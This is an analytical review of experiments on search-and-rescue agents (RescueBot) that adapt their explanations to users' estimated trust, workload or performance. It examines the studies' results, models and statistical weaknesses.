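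Afterwards, participants had to predict what the agents would do in new situations, such as whether one agent would accept a request from another. They scored 0.74 on average after working with agents that explained themselves and 0.59 after working with agents that did not. With explanations, they also gave more valid reasons for handing over or accepting tasks. But their mental models improved only in part, because explanations did not significantly improve their knowledge of which agent was best at which task.

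The kind of explanation may account for much of the difference from the Delft result. An agent might refuse a task because it lacks the skill, is too busy or is too far away, and a teammate cannot tell which unless the agent gives a reason. Many of RescueBot's reasons were easier to guess. For example, it said it was picking up a victim because the victim "should be transported to the drop zone", which every participant already knew.

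Schadd and colleagues also tested what people could predict, while the Delft researchers asked participants to rate their own understanding. In the TNO experiment, participants who had received explanations predicted better but were not significantly more certain of their predictions, so a questionnaire about how well they understood the agents might not have detected the improvement.

Schadd and colleagues conclude that the explanations did not improve team performance, but they based this conclusion on questionnaires. Participants rated the collaboration as equally fluent with and without explanations. For mental effort, the article's statistical table shows a significant effect of explanations (p = 0.012), while its text reports none.

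A pilot with only artificial agents gives some reason to expect that explanations help on a more direct measure, completion time. Teams whose agents knew each other's skills and exchanged tasks accordingly finished an easy version of the ship mission in little more than half the time. The researchers' data release, *I'm afraid I can't do that, Dave* (2021), includes completion times for the teams with human members, so someone could still check whether explanations made them faster.

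## The 2023 experiment on explanations adapted to the user

The adaptive robot of 2022 shortened its messages by the same fixed rules for every participant. But the drone that Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman imagined in 2021, which would not give explanations to a busy firefighter, needs a user model, a running estimate of something about its user, such as how busy they are. In 2023 the three researchers, with Can Parlar and Marin Vogel, tested agents with three such models. One estimated the user's trust, one performance and one workload, and each agent gave more or less explanation depending on its estimate.

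Verhagen and colleagues had 60 people each complete one mission with one of four versions of RescueBot. The fourth version was a baseline without a user model. Each mission lasted eight minutes, and obstacles blocked many of the areas. The team earned six points for each critically injured victim it rescued and three for each mildly injured one, up to 36 points.

The performance model came from Parlar's bachelor's project, the trust model from Vogel's, and the workload model from that of a third student, Zhiqiang Lei. The students' write-ups contain results that the short 2023 paper leaves out, and some of these affect how to interpret the paper.

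### Advice from nine people

Whenever RescueBot found an obstacle or a victim, it suggested what to do and the participant decided. To prepare this advice, the researchers showed nine people the grid world, gave them dilemmas from the task, and asked what they would do and which features of the situation mattered most. The researchers based the suggestions and three kinds of explanation on the answers.

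In *Tailoring User-Aware Agent Explanations to Properly Align Human Trust*, Vogel (2022) built an agent based on this material. In one message shown on Vogel's poster, the agent, RescueBot, has found a rock and suggests leaving it and continuing the search. The confidence explanation is that "8/9 rescuers would decide the same". The feature explanation is that the participant and RescueBot are far apart. The counterfactual explanation is that RescueBot would have suggested removing the rock if the team had found more than one critically injured victim.

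The confidence figure is the level of agreement among nine people, but it is easy to misread as the chance that the advice is right. The message also calls the nine rescuers, while the 2023 paper describes them only as people, so participants may have overestimated the expertise behind the advice.

All four agents used these kinds of explanation. The baseline agent combined them at random for each suggestion.

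### Three user models

The trust-aware agent kept a trust estimate between 0 and 1. The estimate rose when the participant followed a suggestion and fell by a larger amount when the participant ignored one. Suggestions with low confidence changed it less. The agent gave only the suggestion when the estimate was in the top quarter of the scale. It added another explanation for each quarter further down, first confidence, then the feature, and then the counterfactual. Vogel assumed that a distrustful user needs convincing, while a trusting one can do without the explanations.

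The performance-aware agent compared the team's actual score with a predicted one and explained more when performance fell. In Parlar's version, the messages could also include tips, reminders and motivational remarks.

Lei (2022), in *Using Human Workload to Adjust Agent Explanations in Human-agent Teamwork*, gives the workload model in full:

cognitive load = 0.2 × time occupied + 0.8 × task switching

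affective load = 0.5 × severity + 0.5 × time pressure

workload = 0.5 × cognitive load + 0.5 × affective load

All four inputs run from 0 to 1. Time occupied is the share of the current minute that the participant spends working. It has little weight because RescueBot can only observe the participant from nearby. Task switching is the number of tasks so far divided by the time elapsed. Severity is 1/3 while the participant is walking, 2/3 while removing an obstacle, and 1 while handling a victim. Time pressure grows steadily through the mission and drops by 0.1 with each critically injured victim rescued.

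The agent gave all three explanations when the estimated workload was 0.25 or lower. It dropped the counterfactual above 0.25, the feature above 0.5 and the confidence above 0.75. Time pressure makes up a quarter of the workload estimate, so if it rises from 0 to 1 over the mission, that alone can make the agent drop about one explanation.

The rules for performance and workload can contradict each other. If a participant is behind on points with two minutes left and is rushing from task to task, the performance-aware agent would send longer messages and the workload-aware agent would send shorter ones.

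There is also little evidence that the agent's models measured participants' trust and workload. Lei found a correlation of −0.1 between the agent's workload estimate and the workload participants reported, and Vogel found a correlation of 0.19 for trust. The samples were small (15 and 26 people), so the true correlations could be moderate, but Vogel concluded that counting ignored suggestions was too simple a way to estimate trust.

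### Lower scores and more satisfied users

The researchers compared each adaptive agent with the baseline and reported four significant differences:

| Agent and measure | Adaptive agent | Baseline | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance-aware: score | 19.2 | 25.0 | 0.025 |
| Performance-aware: satisfaction with explanations (1–5) | 4.23 | 3.74 | 0.0063 |
| Workload-aware: trust (1–5) | 3.77 | 3.43 | 0.028 |
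| Trust-aware: trust (average rank) | 36.5 | 21.9 | 0.041 |

They had expected each agent to improve the factor it adapted to, but only the trust-aware agent did so significantly. Participants with the workload-aware agent reported a slightly higher workload than the baseline group (54 against 49 out of 100), though this difference could easily be due to chance. The performance-aware agent lowered its teams' scores by 5.8 points compared with the baseline teams, roughly the value of one critically injured victim.

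Verhagen and colleagues think the time spent reading messages caused the loss. The participants who did worst received the longest messages. Someone who fell behind would get more text, spend more of the remaining time reading it, fall further behind, and so keep getting long messages.

The full message on Vogel's poster has 48 words and the bare suggestion 19, a difference of about seven seconds at four words a second. If RescueBot asked about all 12 obstacles and all eight injured victims, the extra reading would take around two of the eight minutes. The baseline's random mix would add perhaps half as much. A participant who always got the full text would lose about one minute more than a baseline participant, and the baseline teams earned about three points a minute. By this rough calculation, reading could explain up to half of the gap, and Parlar's extra tips some of the rest.

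But nobody has shown that the loop happened. The agent's rule guarantees that struggling participants get the most text, so finding long messages and low scores together does not reveal which caused which. The group of 15 may simply have included some weaker players. Parlar also blamed long and frequent messages for the lower performance. On the other hand, most participants told Vogel that they had not noticed the suggestions changing, and many described looking only at the available options and deciding by intuition. People who skip the explanations don't lose time reading them. (Vogel's participants had worked with the trust-aware or the baseline agent, so those with the performance-aware agent may have behaved differently.)

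Participants rated the explanations rather than their effect on the score, and someone who is doing badly may well appreciate an agent that offers more help, which could account for the higher satisfaction. This is a reason for a fire brigade not to choose a system based on how much users say they like its explanations.

### Nine comparisons with one baseline group

Three agents and three outcomes (score, trust and satisfaction) make nine comparisons, and the paper mentions no correction for this. A Bonferroni correction would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0056. None of the four results below 0.05 meets that threshold, although satisfaction comes close. The researchers also measured workload and task completeness, and counting those would make the threshold stricter. However, Bonferroni is conservative, and four results below 0.05 are more than one would expect from nine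 independent tests if there were no real effects.

However, all three agents were evidently compared with the same 15 people, so the tests were not independent. The baseline score in Lei's thesis matches the 2023 paper's to the second decimal, in both the average and the spread, and Vogel's baseline averages match Lei's. If those 15 people were good players who were slow to trust a robot, every adaptive agent would look worse on score and better on trust. Verhagen and colleagues conclude that personalised explanations seem to benefit trust whichever factor the agent adapts to. Two comparisons with one shared group are weak evidence for this, especially as the performance-aware agent did not raise trust significantly.

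The trust-aware result is also fragile. Vogel's thesis covered 11 users of that agent and found no significant effect on trust (3.71 against 3.46, p = 0.34), while the 2023 paper has 15 users and p = 0.041. Adding four people was reasonable, since Vogel had aimed for 15 from the start. The paper also compared ranks, which are less sensitive to a few extreme scores than the averages Vogel compared. The result still needs repeating because it depends on those four people or on the choice of test.

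Even if the effects are real, they may have little to do with adaptation. The baseline agent changed its explanations at random, giving a confidence figure for one rock and a counterfactual for the next. Lei suggests that participants may have trusted the workload-aware agent more because it followed a fixed principle. An agent that always gave the same kind of explanation would have been a better comparison, because it would separate the benefit of adapting to a person from that of being consistent.

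### Whether the advice deserved the trust

Higher trust is an improvement only if the agent is trustworthy, and the 2023 experiment did not measure the quality of RescueBot's advice. The available results do not suggest that following the advice helped much. Participants with the workload-aware agent ignored 16% of its suggestions, compared with 29% in the baseline group, but scored no higher (24.2 compared with 25.0).

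The trust-aware agent's rule has this problem. It treats every ignored suggestion as a sign of too little trust and responds with more reasons to agree. But a participant may ignore a suggestion because it is bad. Someone who can see that the rock is worth removing, and says so several times, gets increasingly elaborate arguments for leaving rocks alone. A participant who follows every suggestion gets no explanations, and not the confidence figure that might show them that only five of the nine people agreed. Vogel set out to align trust with trustworthiness, but this rule can only do that for users who trust too little.

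A better rule might respond to the quality of the advice as well as to the user, for example by always showing the confidence level when it is low. Testing this would require a mission in which some of the advice is wrong, as in the 2024 trust-calibration experiment. Researchers could then count how often participants reject the bad suggestions.

### Adaptation without individual differences

*The Influence of Adapting an Agent's Explanation Style to a Human Team Leader Role* (Kap, 2022), another Delft experiment, found a similar pattern. Kap wanted a robot to choose the kind of explanation that suits its user's role in the team. Kap first asked 21 people to rank five kinds of explanation, once as the team leader and once in the robot's role. Their preferences did not differ significantly between the roles, and feature explanations ranked highest in nearly every situation. Kap therefore built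 an "adaptive" robot that alternated between the two most popular kinds for each type of situation, and compared it with one that chose at random.

All 46 participants played the team leader. Those with the adaptive robot trusted it more (5.32 versus 4.84 on a seven-point scale), were more satisfied with its explanations and felt they understood it better. They did not save significantly more survivors or have significantly better situation awareness. They also followed the robot's advice less often, 4.7 times on average versus 6.2. In Lei's experiment, higher trust was associated with following more advice, so trust ratings alone do not predict how often people will follow advice.

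Kap's robot gave everyone popular explanations and did not adapt to differences between users, since every participant had the same role. This alone raised trust and satisfaction above the levels for a random mix of explanations, which makes it more plausible that the 2023 agents also benefited from being compared with a weak baseline.

Adapting explanations to the user is only worthwhile if different people do better with different explanations. In *Exploring the effect of the information amount in explanation on different gaming expertise levels*, Zhou (2023) tested whether gaming expertise makes such a difference, since experienced gamers might be able to take in more text during a rescue. Zhou compared shorter and more detailed explanations with 42 participants across three levels of expertise, and found no evidence that matching the amount of information to expertise would help. Participants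 who reported a higher workload were less satisfied with the explanations, which gives some support to adapting to workload instead, if the agent can estimate it.

Verhagen did not make the 2023 study a chapter of the 2026 dissertation. He argues there that researchers need to know when explanations help or harm a team before they develop agents that adapt explanations to the user, and he leaves user models to future work. The dissertation's firefighting robot, TEAMS, uses a simpler approach in which the operator can ask for explanations. Verhagen proposes comparing the two approaches on understanding, workload, trust calibration and performance. Operators who ask for an explanation show that they want one, whereas RescueBot had to infer this from ignored suggestions or a falling score.
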